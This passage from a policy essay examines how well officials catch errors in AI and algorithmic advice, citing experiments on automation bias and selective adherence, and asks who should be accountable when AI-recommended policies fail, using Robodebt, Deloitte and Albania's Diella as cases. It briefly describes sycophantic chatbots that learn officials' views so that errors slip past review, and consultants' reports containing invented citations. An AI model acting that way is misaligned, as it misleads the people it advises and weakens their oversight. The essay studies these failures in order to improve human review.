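Reviewers can accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny, which psychologists call automation bias. They can also follow it mainly when it agrees with what they already believed. This is called selective adherence, and it is harder to notice because the reviewer does reject some advice. A reviewer who is too suspicious will reject good advice along with the bad.

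### Caseworkers and food stamps

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles who help people apply for public benefits. The caseworkers worked for nonprofits, not the government, and had four years' experience on average. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about food stamps, such as whether an elderly client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The questions were hard because the researchers based them on mistakes that government staff often make.

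Thirty-one caseworkers answered the questions without help. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion next to each question, and the researchers had decided in advance how many suggestions would be wrong.

| Accuracy of the chatbot's suggestions | Caseworkers' average score |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | about 57% |
| 80–93% | about 73% |
| 96–100% | about 76% |

Even the worst chatbots helped on average, but caseworkers were poor at telling good suggestions from bad. When Gosciak and colleagues asked them how accurate their chatbot had been, their estimates had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04). They said they followed about 70% of the suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not vary noticeably with the chatbot's quality. As a result, they ignored a lot of correct advice. On the hardest questions, caseworkers with a perfect chatbot scored 65%, although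 following every suggestion would have scored 100%.

Caseworkers were less accurate with a wrong suggestion than with none. On 35 questions that the researchers could compare directly, they scored 38% unaided, 73% with a correct suggestion and about 20% with a wrong one. A wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds on easy questions, although only four of the 35 were easy.

These figures can be used to estimate how good a chatbot has to be before it helps. If it is right a fraction p of the time, the average score on the 35 questions is roughly

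20 + 53 × p

per cent, which exceeds the unaided 38% once p is above about a third. The requirement is much stricter when people already know the subject. Suppose they would score 80% unaided, 27% with wrong advice and 95% with right advice. The chatbot would then have to be right 78% of the time just to do no harm. An experienced tax official therefore needs a better chatbot than a newcomer does.

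The caseworkers had agreed not to look anything up and typically spent less than 40 seconds on a question. An official with more time and access to sources should catch more mistakes. But 37% of the caseworkers failed a check of whether they were reading the instructions carefully, and officials get tired and distracted too.

### Which teacher should go?

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants imagined sitting on a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written appraisal and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst appraisal, so participants had to choose whether to trust the scores or the appraisals. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores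 and others that consultants had.

In the second and third experiments, the lowest-scoring teacher had a typical Dutch surname for some participants and a Moroccan one for others. The table shows how many participants followed the score by dismissing that teacher.

| Participants | Score from algorithm | Score from consultants | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% | – | – |
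| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

(The surname comparisons leave out participants with a migration background.)

None of the experiments found automation bias, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc defined as trusting an algorithm more than human experts. Civil servants trusted the algorithm less than human experts. Most participants in every group ignored the score and dismissed the teacher with the worst appraisal.

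The second experiment did find selective adherence. Citizens were more willing to act on a low score when it belonged to a teacher with a Moroccan name, which fits a common prejudice. The evidence is fairly weak, because the difference was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. The difference was also no larger for algorithms than for consultants. Among participants who thought an algorithm had produced the score, it was only one percentage point.

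The pattern reversed among civil servants, who were less likely to dismiss the Moroccan-Dutch teacher. They answered in February 2021, a few weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of possible fraud, and had wrongly accused thousands of families. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination, but acknowledge that some may have given the answer that looked best. Either way, the experiment is weak evidence of how civil servants behave when there has been no recent scandal.

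These experiments don't show that people are good at catching bad advice. Participants had read that the scores were 95% accurate, and if that had been true, many of them would have been rejecting good advice. They also had an easy reason to disagree, because a contradictory appraisal appeared beside the score. The caseworkers in Los Angeles could compare the chatbot's answers only with their own memory. A minister reading a chatbot's briefing is usually in the caseworkers' position, unless someone has prepared a second view.

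### Welcome advice gets less scrutiny

Other research finds selective adherence more often than blind trust. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *‘Just like I thought’*, found that frontline officials trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgement. In interviews for Snow's *From satisficing to artificing*, most frontline officials described combining an algorithm's output with their own judgement. Some avoided the algorithm, and few deferred to it. But interviews can miss automation bias, because people may not notice how much advice has influenced them.

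Politicians' existing attitudes also affect how they interpret evidence about policy. *The role of evidence in politics*, by Baekgaard and colleagues, found this bias in survey experiments with 954 Danish politicians. The researchers had expected more evidence to reduce the bias, but it made the bias worse.

Selective adherence is especially dangerous when chatbots are sycophantic. Suppose an official catches 60% of the errors in unwelcome advice but only 20% of those in welcome advice. If errors are split evenly between the two, the official catches 40% of them. If the chatbot has learned the official's opinions and 90% of the errors now come in welcome advice, the official catches only 24% (0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 60%), despite checking each kind of advice as carefully as before.

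### What managers in Peru knew

Human judgement is most valuable when people know something that the system does not. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, studied this at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, which had a large backlog of cases against companies. Managers normally assigned each case to a legal analyst. In the second half of 2023, the agency randomly chose some analysts to get their cases instead from an algorithm that balanced workloads and prioritised cases that were about to expire. The experiment covered 95 analysts and 1,405 cases.

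Analysts finished about 40% of all cases by the end of the year. The share was about 5 percentage points lower when the algorithm replaced the managers, but a difference this large could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and the estimate is much less certain without adjustment for differences between analysts and cases. The algorithm had no detectable effect on fines or appeals.

The managers seem to have done better by matching analysts to suitable cases. When managers assigned the work, experienced analysts were 15 points more likely than others to get a given complex case. Under the algorithm the difference was only 3 points, and nearly all the lost output came from complex cases. Managers also knew who wrote well, who understood a particular industry and who was reliable under pressure, none of which was in the agency's data.

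A better algorithm could fix some of this by taking into account analysts' experience, which is in the agency's personnel records. But 34 of the analysts had not been hired when the agency ran the algorithm, so it had no information about them. Managers could get to know them before deciding.

The agency also tested a milder use of the same software, showing analysts a suggested completion date for some cases. This raised the share finished on time by about 4 percentage points. The gain appeared mainly where managers still assigned the work, although the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

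The experiment compared managers with an algorithm, but did not test managers who could see and change the algorithm's suggestions, which would be closer to how ministries use AI advice. Still, the finding suggests that reviewers should concentrate on information the software could not have had. For example, an official who knows that two regional offices are about to merge can improve a chatbot's plan for them in ways that checking its arithmetic would not.

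### Does a human reviewer excuse a bad system?

Governments often require human review by law or in guidance. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

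Green argues that these policies fail because people can't do what they require. People accept bad advice and reject good advice, and when they override an algorithm they usually make the result worse. American judges, for example, have often overridden algorithms that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, and their overrides have been harsher for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. Green mentions an exception in Pennsylvania, where staff screening reports of child neglect overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

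Green also argues that these policies do harm despite looking like a precaution. A government that would not trust an algorithm on its own can adopt it anyway by promising that a person will check the results. If that person can't check them reliably, the promise makes a flawed system acceptable without making it safer. The promise also lets the people who chose the system blame the reviewer for its mistakes.

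Green's main example is a Wisconsin case about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The state's supreme court had doubts about its accuracy and fairness, but let judges use it in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion. It upheld the sentence in this case because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is circular, because there is no reason to use a score that can't change any sentence, and if it can change one, the court's doubts about its quality still matter.

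A department could make the same mistake with a chatbot by praising its research while telling staff to check every answer. The chatbot would save no time if staff had to redo all the research, but unless they do, the department is relying on the chatbot more than it admits.

Green is right that having a reviewer doesn't justify adopting a system that would otherwise be unacceptable. But it doesn't follow that officials should do without AI advice. The caseworkers were bad at judging their chatbot and still did much better with it than without it, and Green accepts that algorithms can make people's predictions more accurate. Most of Green's examples also concern decisions about individuals, which judges or police officers make alone and in large numbers. A tax reform usually goes through economists, lawyers and a parliament over many months. These reviewers help only if they form their own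 views, which they may not do if they all start from the same AI-written briefing.

### Would training help?

Green expects that better design and training could improve human review somewhat, but notes that in past research training reduced automation bias without eliminating it. A trial with doctors in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, supports the view that training is not a complete fix. The 44 doctors had each taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

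Those doctors scored 14 points lower than the others after statistical adjustment. They were free to ignore ChatGPT, but about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. The course did not prevent this loss, though it may have made it smaller. The trial could not test that because it had no group of untrained doctors.

Knowing the subject well gives some protection against bad recommendations. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which tested decisions about tutoring, tutors gave wrong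 answers 66% of the time when the AI's label was wrong, compared with 75.5% for people without a tutoring background.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias in only about 7% of cases when medical experts examined tissue samples. Time pressure didn't make the bias more frequent but did seem to make it more severe. Time pressure could have the same effect on ministers who settle policies overnight.

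### Would it help to show how sure the system is?

In principle, a reviewer who knows which recommendations are shaky can spend more time on them. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing people the AI's confidence helped them rely on the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an earlier study of house-price estimates in which confidence scores helped people judge how far to trust a model. Gosciak and colleagues warn that such scores may still not improve accuracy if people and models tend to get the same questions wrong.

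A system's stated confidence is useful only if it is accurate. Vivalt asked models to give ranges with their forecasts, and those ranges were mostly accurate. But the chatbot in AlgorithmWatch's test expressed medium confidence in opposite conclusions for two politicians. A department would need to check a system's past confidence against results before showing its stated confidence to ministers.

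Citations can also help reviewers decide what to trust, but they can make wrong answers more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered medical questions alone and then with a language model's help, which raised their accuracy from 71% to 83%. Doctors who had been wrong switched to the model's correct answer 34% of the time when they saw no supporting source among its citations, and 77% of the time when they saw one. Doctors who had been right resisted the model's wrong answer 92% of the time when they saw no supporting source, but only 35% of the time when they saw one. The doctors themselves judged whether the sources were supportive, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Still, an official who checks that a briefing's references exist and sound relevant may become more confident in a wrong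 conclusion.

Explanations may not help people catch bad recommendations either. Green cites studies in which explanations increased people's trust in an algorithm even when it was wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not solve the problem.

### Should officials write down their own view first?

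People who reach their own conclusion before seeing the machine's have something to compare it with. Green considers this approach one of the more promising ideas, and cites experiments in which it improved the way people used algorithms. But *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested it with 70 American doctors and found no clear benefit. Some doctors saw the AI's analysis of a case from the start. Others wrote down their own diagnosis first, and then got the AI's analysis with a summary of where the two agreed and disagreed.

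Doctors who saw the AI first averaged 85% and those who answered first averaged 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI first did better by about 9 points. Both groups beat the 75% average of doctors who had only conventional resources.

The trial was a poor test of whether doctors catch errors, because the AI alone did at least as well as the doctors using it. When advice is that good, anything that makes people more attached to their first answer will tend to lower their scores. The idea might do much better in a trial with planted errors, like the one in Pakistan.

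Doctors in the study pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. The system had instructions to analyse the case independently, but Everett and colleagues saw signs in the transcripts that the doctors' answers had influenced it. Officials who write down a view first should therefore keep it out of the prompt, or the chatbot may just agree with them.

Writing down a view could also make selective adherence worse. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), when people's first answers to reasoning puzzles differed from the AI's, the least confident people switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time and the most confident 36% of the time. This pattern helps only if confident people are usually right, and the officials Vivalt and Coville studied were more confident than researchers but less well informed.

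Keeping dated records of officials' first views still lets a department check later how often AI advice changed those views, and whether the changes were for the better. None of these trials measured that benefit.

### Reviewing advice that has no right answer

Most of these experiments could measure mistakes because the questions had known answers, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of a medical journey. Whether a country should raise its retirement age depends partly on values, and the effects of raising it may take decades to appear. A doctor often finds out within weeks that a diagnosis was wrong, and can learn when to distrust the software. An official who accepts bad advice on pensions may not get that chance, because the mistake may go unnoticed until after the official has retired.

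There is hardly any direct evidence on whether officials who make policy catch bad recommendations. *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* (De Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a registered trial in Sri Lanka that has no results yet. From September 2026 to September 2027, half of about 60 mid- and senior-level officials will get an AI tool for searching government documents and evaluations. The trial will mainly measure the officials' attitudes and reported use of evidence, and it is big enough to detect only large effects, of about 0.73 standard deviations or more.

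Governments can study their own staff without waiting for academic trials. Britain's Cabinet Office has built a toolkit for finding hidden risks in how people use AI, because disclaimers and human oversight are not always enough. According to the OECD's *AI in Government*, the toolkit helped identify biased messaging in a case involving 6,000 government staff.

Green would go further and make agencies prove that human review works before they rely on it. Agencies would test it first with ordinary people and then with the staff who will do the job, publish the evidence for public approval, and keep monitoring it once the system was in use.

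A ministry could adapt this to policy advice by planting known errors in draft briefings and counting how many its officials find, as long as someone removes the remaining errors before a minister reads the briefings. If officials missed 8 of 20, that would show that a substantial share gets through, though with a sample this small the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 60%. The planted errors can include invented figures, missing options and studies that don't support the claim, but the test can't show whether officials would recognise a bad pension reform. Half of the errors should favour policies the officials are known to like.

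## Who should answer for a recommendation that an official adopts?

Suppose a minister adopts a policy that a chatbot recommended, and the policy fails badly. Everyone involved has an excuse, and some of the excuses are good. The minister relied on the department's briefing, the department relied on the software, and the software company never promised that its product could design policy.

In 2007 the political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A minister answers to parliament, for example, and a consultancy to its client and perhaps to a professional body.

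Under this definition, people may have to answer for a failure that was not their fault. Even GPT-6 Astra's forecasts were sometimes far off, so a ministry that used them carefully would still fund some programmes that turned out to be useless. The minister should have to explain these failures to parliament, which might reasonably conclude that the decisions were sensible but unlucky.

### How AI advice gets in the way

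Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, divides accountability into three stages (information, explanation and consequences) and argues that AI can disrupt all of them.

A forum first needs to know what happened. In the Wisconsin case about COMPAS, the judge referred to the defendant's risk score when sentencing him to six years in prison. The company behind COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret and did not disclose it to the judge or the defendant. Policy advice can be even more secret, because a parliament may not know that an official consulted a chatbot, as the argument over the tariff formula showed.

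Another difficulty is that even engineers often can't trace how a complex model reached its answer, and programs meant to explain such models only approximate them. Busuioc therefore recommends simple models that people can read when the stakes are high, and notes that models with two or three features have predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which uses 137. A ministry can follow this advice when it wants a model to learn a rule from past data, but not when it wants one to draft a briefing, because no simple model can do that.

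A judge who relies on a risk score may have no other reason to give for a decision, whereas a minister can defend a tax by pointing to evidence of its effects, whoever suggested it. But a minister whose only reason is a number from a model is in the same position as the judge. The Point's *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy* (2026) gives an example from New South Wales, where the state's Productivity Commission claimed that technologies such as AI could raise productivity growth to 2.0% a year. The Commission cited modelling "powered by Faethm AI" but never properly explained it, so anyone who doubted the figure would have had little to argue with.

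Consequences depend on both of the earlier stages, since a forum can't punish a failure or compensate anyone for it until somebody has found it. Failures are hard to find in general policies. For example, a school programme that achieves nothing looks the same whether the forecast behind it was careless or just unlucky. Busuioc insists that none of this excuses public servants from their duty to give reasons for what they do.

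### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

Governments had trouble assigning responsibility long before they used AI. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands*, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for any of them. When a government uses an AI system, the people who built it, chose its training data and sold it also contribute.

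The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a *responsibility gap*. With an ordinary machine, the operator answers for how it is used and the manufacturer for its defects. But a learning machine may behave in ways that neither could predict or control, and Matthias thought it unjust to blame people for that behaviour.

Policy advice is a fairly weak example of this gap, because an official has to adopt it first. The chatbot company and the ministry both know that chatbots produce false sentences, and either can take precautions. The fact that nobody at the company could predict a particular false sentence in a briefing on pensions therefore doesn't excuse either of them.

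The opposite danger is that a person who had little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation and its makers. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the passengers. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. The driver had been streaming a television show and bore some of the blame, but Uber had also kept the car's built-in emergency braking switched off while its own software was driving.

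In a ministry, the person most likely to end up in this position is the junior official who typed the question or checked the draft. Experiments on human review suggest that even a conscientious official will miss many errors.

To avoid both mistakes, it helps to ask whether each party that might have to answer for a bad recommendation could have known about the fault, whether they could have acted differently, and whether anyone can impose consequences on them.

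### The official who said yes

The case for holding the adopting official responsible is that only the official has the authority to turn a recommendation into policy, and the official can always refuse it or ask for more evidence. Parliament, voters or a superior can then impose consequences on the official. Busuioc holds that individual decision-makers are responsible for outcomes even when software advised them, and that anyone who relies on a model must understand roughly how it works and how it might fail.

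A case from Tasmania, which The Point also describes, fits this view well. The state's planning minister, Felix Ellis, supported a luxury hotel's bid for "major project" status because of the number of jobs the developer said it would create. When the Treasury questioned the number, officials responded that they had judged it "reasonable" after using Microsoft's Copilot, a chatbot with no obvious means of checking it. The officials knew that human experts had doubts, and they could have asked the Treasury to explain them.

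A minister may approve dozens of papers in a week, and even a careful reader won't notice that a plausible study in a footnote doesn't exist. It is fairer to hold ministers responsible for asking the questions a careful reader would ask, such as how uncertain a forecast is or whether anyone has tried the policy before.

Blame can also distort how officials use advice. If officials get into trouble for following bad advice but never for ignoring good advice, they will ignore too much good advice. But if "the system recommended it" is an accepted defence, they will follow the system whenever a decision looks risky, which is just as bad. Busuioc cites research suggesting that automated tools can act as "moral buffers", which make people feel less responsible for what they decide.

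### The agency, and the lesson of Robodebt

One argument for holding the agency responsible is that it chooses its software, trains its staff and decides how much time they get for checking. It also outlasts any minister and has money to compensate people. *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes* (Sill, 2026) extends this argument to systems bought from a supplier. Busuioc similarly expects public managers to have tools independently tested before buying them and to keep monitoring them afterwards.

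Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-known case of an agency failing at this. It issued demands to individuals, but introducing it was an ordinary policy decision, which ministers made on their officials' advice because they expected large savings. The scheme used no AI in the modern sense, only automatic data matching and simple arithmetic.

From 2015 to 2019, the government used the scheme to look for people who had claimed too much in benefits. It took each person's annual income from tax records, divided it by the 26 fortnights in a year, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job, claimed benefits for the other half and truthfully reported no income. Their annual income was A$26,000, so the scheme would treat them as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including when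 they had no job. The government would then demand that they repay some of their benefits unless they could prove otherwise. Staff had previously followed up about 20,000 mismatches a year, but at its height the scheme generated about that many a week.

The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each on average. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 people. It refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

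A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in 2023 and blamed people rather than software. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that using averaged income in this way would require a change in the law, but the proposal to cabinet said none was needed. The commission found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, had failed to ask why the advice had changed and allowed cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the finding. The commission also strongly criticised Kathryn Campbell, who ran the department in charge of the scheme, for doing nothing of substance when evidence emerged that the scheme was illegal.

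Both could have known and acted differently. The Point argues that even an early version of ChatGPT could have spotted the flaw in Robodebt, which is probably true. But officials already had warnings, as they did with the probation reform. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled against debts based on averaging. The department did not appeal, the tribunal did not publish the rulings, and the scheme continued for more than two years. In Bovens's terms, the forum had the information, heard the explanation and rejected it, but no consequences followed.

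Personal consequences for officials came late and were mild. In 2024 the Public Service Commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times in total, but could not penalise those who had already left. Australia's anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate six people referred by the royal commission, and reversed that decision only in February 2025.

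The main weakness of holding only the agency responsible is that it doesn't penalize the officials at fault. Taxpayers, including the people who had received the false demands, funded the compensation, while the officials who ignored the warnings paid none of it. A department can compensate people, but only individuals can feel ashamed or lose a pension, so someone in the department also has to answer personally.

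### The supplier, and three reports by Deloitte

Governments often get AI advice through consultants. A consultancy seems an obvious candidate to answer for a recommendation, because it charges for expertise, knows how its staff produced the report and has time to check it. Three reports by the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte show how this works in practice.

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte about A$440,000 under a December 2024 contract to review its software for automatically penalising jobseekers. The report cited academic papers that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment, according to Fortune (2025). Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, noticed the errors after the department had published the report. Emails released by the department show a senior official asking Deloitte for an explanation by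 the end of the day because a journalist had got in touch.

In its first internal review, Deloitte blamed human error and drew no conclusion about AI, according to RealKM (2025). The corrected report disclosed the use of GPT-4o, which the first version had not mentioned. It also stated that the department held the licence for the AI tools and hosted them on its own system, according to Briefly's *Deloitte is giving the Australian government a partial refund*. The department therefore also bears some responsibility, because it provided the tools and could have asked how Deloitte was using them.

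In a letter of apology to the department, Deloitte (2025) took responsibility for its staff's failure to follow "appropriate review and oversight processes". CFO Dive reported that the firm refunded just over A$97,000, about 22% of the contract, while the department maintained that the substance of the review still stood. A Deloitte partner also left the firm, but Barbara Pocock, a Greens senator, objected that removing one bad apple would not change the culture of a big consultancy. Her objection echoes Elish's worry, although a partner has far more control than a safety driver.

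The second report was a ten-year staffing plan for the health service of Newfoundland and Labrador, a Canadian province. The province paid C$1,598,485 for it, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI errors*. CTV News reported that one of the plan's false references was to a study on whether recruiting health workers locally is good value compared with recruiting them from overseas. A government could choose between the two based on such a study. Paoli (2025) points out in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* that some of the invented studies carried the names of real researchers.

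Journalists found these errors too, about six months after the province published the plan. The province then asked Deloitte to check its own work. The firm accepted that the references were wrong but stood by its recommendations. It said it was "fully responsible for the quality of our work" in a statement quoted in The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*.

It is less clear who could have held the firm to that. A complaint went to the province's accounting regulator, which can caution a firm or suspend its licence (The Independent, *Accounting watchdog to investigate Deloitte over fake citations in $1.6M healthcare report*). In August 2026 the regulator announced that it could not investigate (Brake 2026, *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI*). The same news site obtained emails showing that Deloitte had helped write the government's response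 to the original revelations, which left the government poorly placed to judge the firm.

The third report, on merging three universities in Western Australia, cost the state A$166,000. It suggested that the benefits would far exceed the costs, and Times Higher Education's *Western Australia merger ‘could pay for itself 16 times over’* (2026) describes staff and administrators vowing to fight the plan. This time Deloitte had disclosed in the report that it used AI to gather research, summarise information and proofread. In October 2026 a Reddit user pointed out invented references, which Deloitte called minor errors. *The Guardian* then found that two costs in an appendix added up to A$659 million, not the A$399 million Deloitte had given, according to *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026).

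The state asked for a refund and passed on an assurance that the errors did not affect the findings. In late November it suspended Deloitte from government work, according to Cedar News' *Debacle Reported by Deloitte suspended by WA government after AI* (2026).

In all three cases, the public paid for the reports and outsiders found the errors. The governments had published the reports without noticing that some of the sources did not exist, which anyone can check with a search engine. Shepherd, a public policy academic at Carleton University, told Medicine Hat News (2025) that a Canadian civil servant who handed in such work would face at least a reprimand, but thinks governments also need to oversee their contracts better.

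Refunds are a weak deterrent. Suppose half of reports with invented references go undetected, and a firm refunds 22% of its fee when one is caught. The expected refund is then 11% of the fee, or a little under A$50,000 on the Australian contract. If thorough checking costs more than that, a firm that cared only about this contract would skip it. Losing future work is a much bigger threat. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reports that Deloitte had won contracts worth almost A$25 million from the employment department since 2021, and that by December 2025 officials were reviewing whether it should remain an approved supplier.

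Consultants pass all three tests, but only if the client is willing to punish them. Companies that make language models know roughly how often their models invent sources, and they can warn customers and improve the models. But they can't check most of the briefings, because they never see them. It is reasonable to expect these companies to answer for how well a model performs in general and for any promises they make about it, but not for every policy someone drafts with it.

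### The people who designed and authorised the system

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, thinks that governments look for responsibility too late in the process. *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) describes an imaginary city that buys software to coordinate its traffic, electricity, policing and budget. The city later lets the software set its own intermediate goals. Investment drifts towards neighbourhoods that already do well, and police go where they have recorded the most incidents, which leads them to record even more. Officials approve the results at each stage, and no single decision is clearly wrong.

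Santoro uses the term *oversight fallacy* for the belief that reviewing an AI system's results is enough. The important choices, such as what to maximise and which data to include, came earlier. The people who made them could have known what they were choosing and chosen differently. Busuioc makes the related point that designers in effect become policymakers when they decide how a system trades one value against another.

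When a system has an explicit objective, there is a strong argument that whoever chooses the weights in it should have to defend them. In the two-person society, changing the weight on equality reversed the recommendation, so whoever chose that weight had more influence on the policy than the minister who signed it.

It applies less well to chatbots. Nobody at the company that made the model chose an objective for a particular country's housing policy, and the official's question may have affected the answer more than anything the designers did. Santoro's city software also acts continuously, whereas policy advice has no effect until an official acts on it, so a later review is more likely to work.

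Designers are also hard to hold to account. They may work for a supplier in another country, and a system's behaviour may result from hundreds of small choices by people who have since changed jobs. The people who authorised the system's use are easier to find. Somebody in the agency signed the contract, approved the purpose and decided which tests were sufficient, and that person usually reports to someone who can impose consequences.

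### The system itself

A few people have suggested making AI systems legally responsible for what they do. In 2017 the European Parliament asked whether the most sophisticated robots might be given the status of "electronic persons". The attraction is that this would fill Matthias's gap. Victims could claim compensation from the system, perhaps through compulsory insurance, even if no human could have predicted its mistake.

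If a model were insured against the harm its recommendations cause, some person or company would still have to pay for the insurance, so the arrangement would only hide who was paying. A government can withdraw a model or have it retrained, which may stop the mistake from happening again. It is doubtful that this punishes the model, and the threat of it gives nobody a reason to take more care unless a person or company loses something too. A model can also give a fluent account of why it recommended a policy, but the account may not describe how it reached the answer.

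The system is more useful as evidence. If someone has kept the model and the prompts, an inquiry can run the same request again, change one detail and see whether the advice changes. It can't test a minister's decision this way, because it can't put the minister back in the same position with a different briefing.

Albania has gone furthest in presenting an AI system as an official. Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on a government website. That September the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as a minister and promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible". Albania's constitution, however, requires ministers to be natural persons. According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), the president's decree appointing the cabinet did not list Diella, but made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister".

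There is little sign that Diella, Albania's AI minister, has decided anything. In October 2025, DW found no evidence that it had a real decision-making role, and an IT specialist described it as just a chatbot. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the government had promised that Diella's decisions would be auditable, but had not fully explained how it would oversee tenders.

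The same article describes an investigation into AKSHI, the government agency that built Diella. Prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes. They have charged the agency's director and deputy director and two owners of technology companies, but had not indicted anyone by August. Authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. The contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders.

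The accusations remain unproven and do not show that anyone tampered with Diella. They still illustrate why the people behind a system need scrutiny, however honest the system is supposed to be, because whoever controls the software can decide which bids it sees and how it ranks them. The decree makes Rama answerable if Diella recommends a corrupt contract, which is a better arrangement than his speeches suggest.

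### How the candidates compare

| Candidate | Could they have known? | Could they have acted differently? | Can anyone sanction them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting official | Often, about weak or missing evidence; rarely, about a false footnote | Yes, by refusing or asking for more | Yes: parliament, voters or superiors, if the official is still in office |
| Agency | Yes, if it tests its tools and listens to warnings | Yes | Yes, but taxpayers bear the cost |
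| Consultant | Yes, about its own report | Yes | Yes, if the client is willing |
| Model company | In general, but not about one briefing | It can warn customers and improve the model | Partly, through customers and courts |
| Designers and authorisers | Yes, about objectives and data | Yes, before the system is in use | Authorisers more easily than designers |
| The system | Unclear | Only if people change it | No |

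The main argument for sharing responsibility is that no single party could have known about every kind of fault in a recommendation. A minister can judge whether a goal is worth pursuing but not whether 200 references are genuine, while a consultant's researcher can check the references but not judge the goal.

### Dividing responsibility in advance

After a failure, everyone has a reason to describe their own job as narrowly as possible. Santoro would therefore settle the division of responsibility before a system is in use. Legislatures would set basic limits, agencies would turn these into rules for each use, and suppliers would have to show that they could meet the rules before winning a contract. The limits would cover what a system may optimise, which data it may use, when it may act alone, and when someone must review it or switch it off.

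A ministry could do something similar for policy advice. Suppose it is considering a tutoring programme that an AI system forecasts will raise test scores by 0.20 SD. It could divide the work like this:

- The supplier reports how far off the system's past forecasts have been.
- A named analyst confirms that every cited study exists and supports the claim attached to it.
- The chief economist signs off the estimate and its range.
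- The minister sets the objective, takes the decision and answers to parliament for the whole policy.

Suppose the programme turns out to have no effect. If the briefing relied on an invented study, the analyst has to explain how it got through. If the system had done badly on similar programmes and the supplier concealed this, the supplier is at fault. If the range included zero and the economist left it out, the economist has to explain why. If the minister saw the range and went ahead without a pilot, the minister has to defend that choice. If everyone did their job and the result was bad luck, nobody deserves punishment, but the minister still has to account for the money.

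The usual objection is that when everyone is responsible, nobody is. People check less carefully when they believe that somebody else will also check. Suppose one reviewer with sole responsibility would catch 70% of errors. Three reviewers who each rely on the others might catch only 30% each. Even if they tend to miss different errors, together they catch

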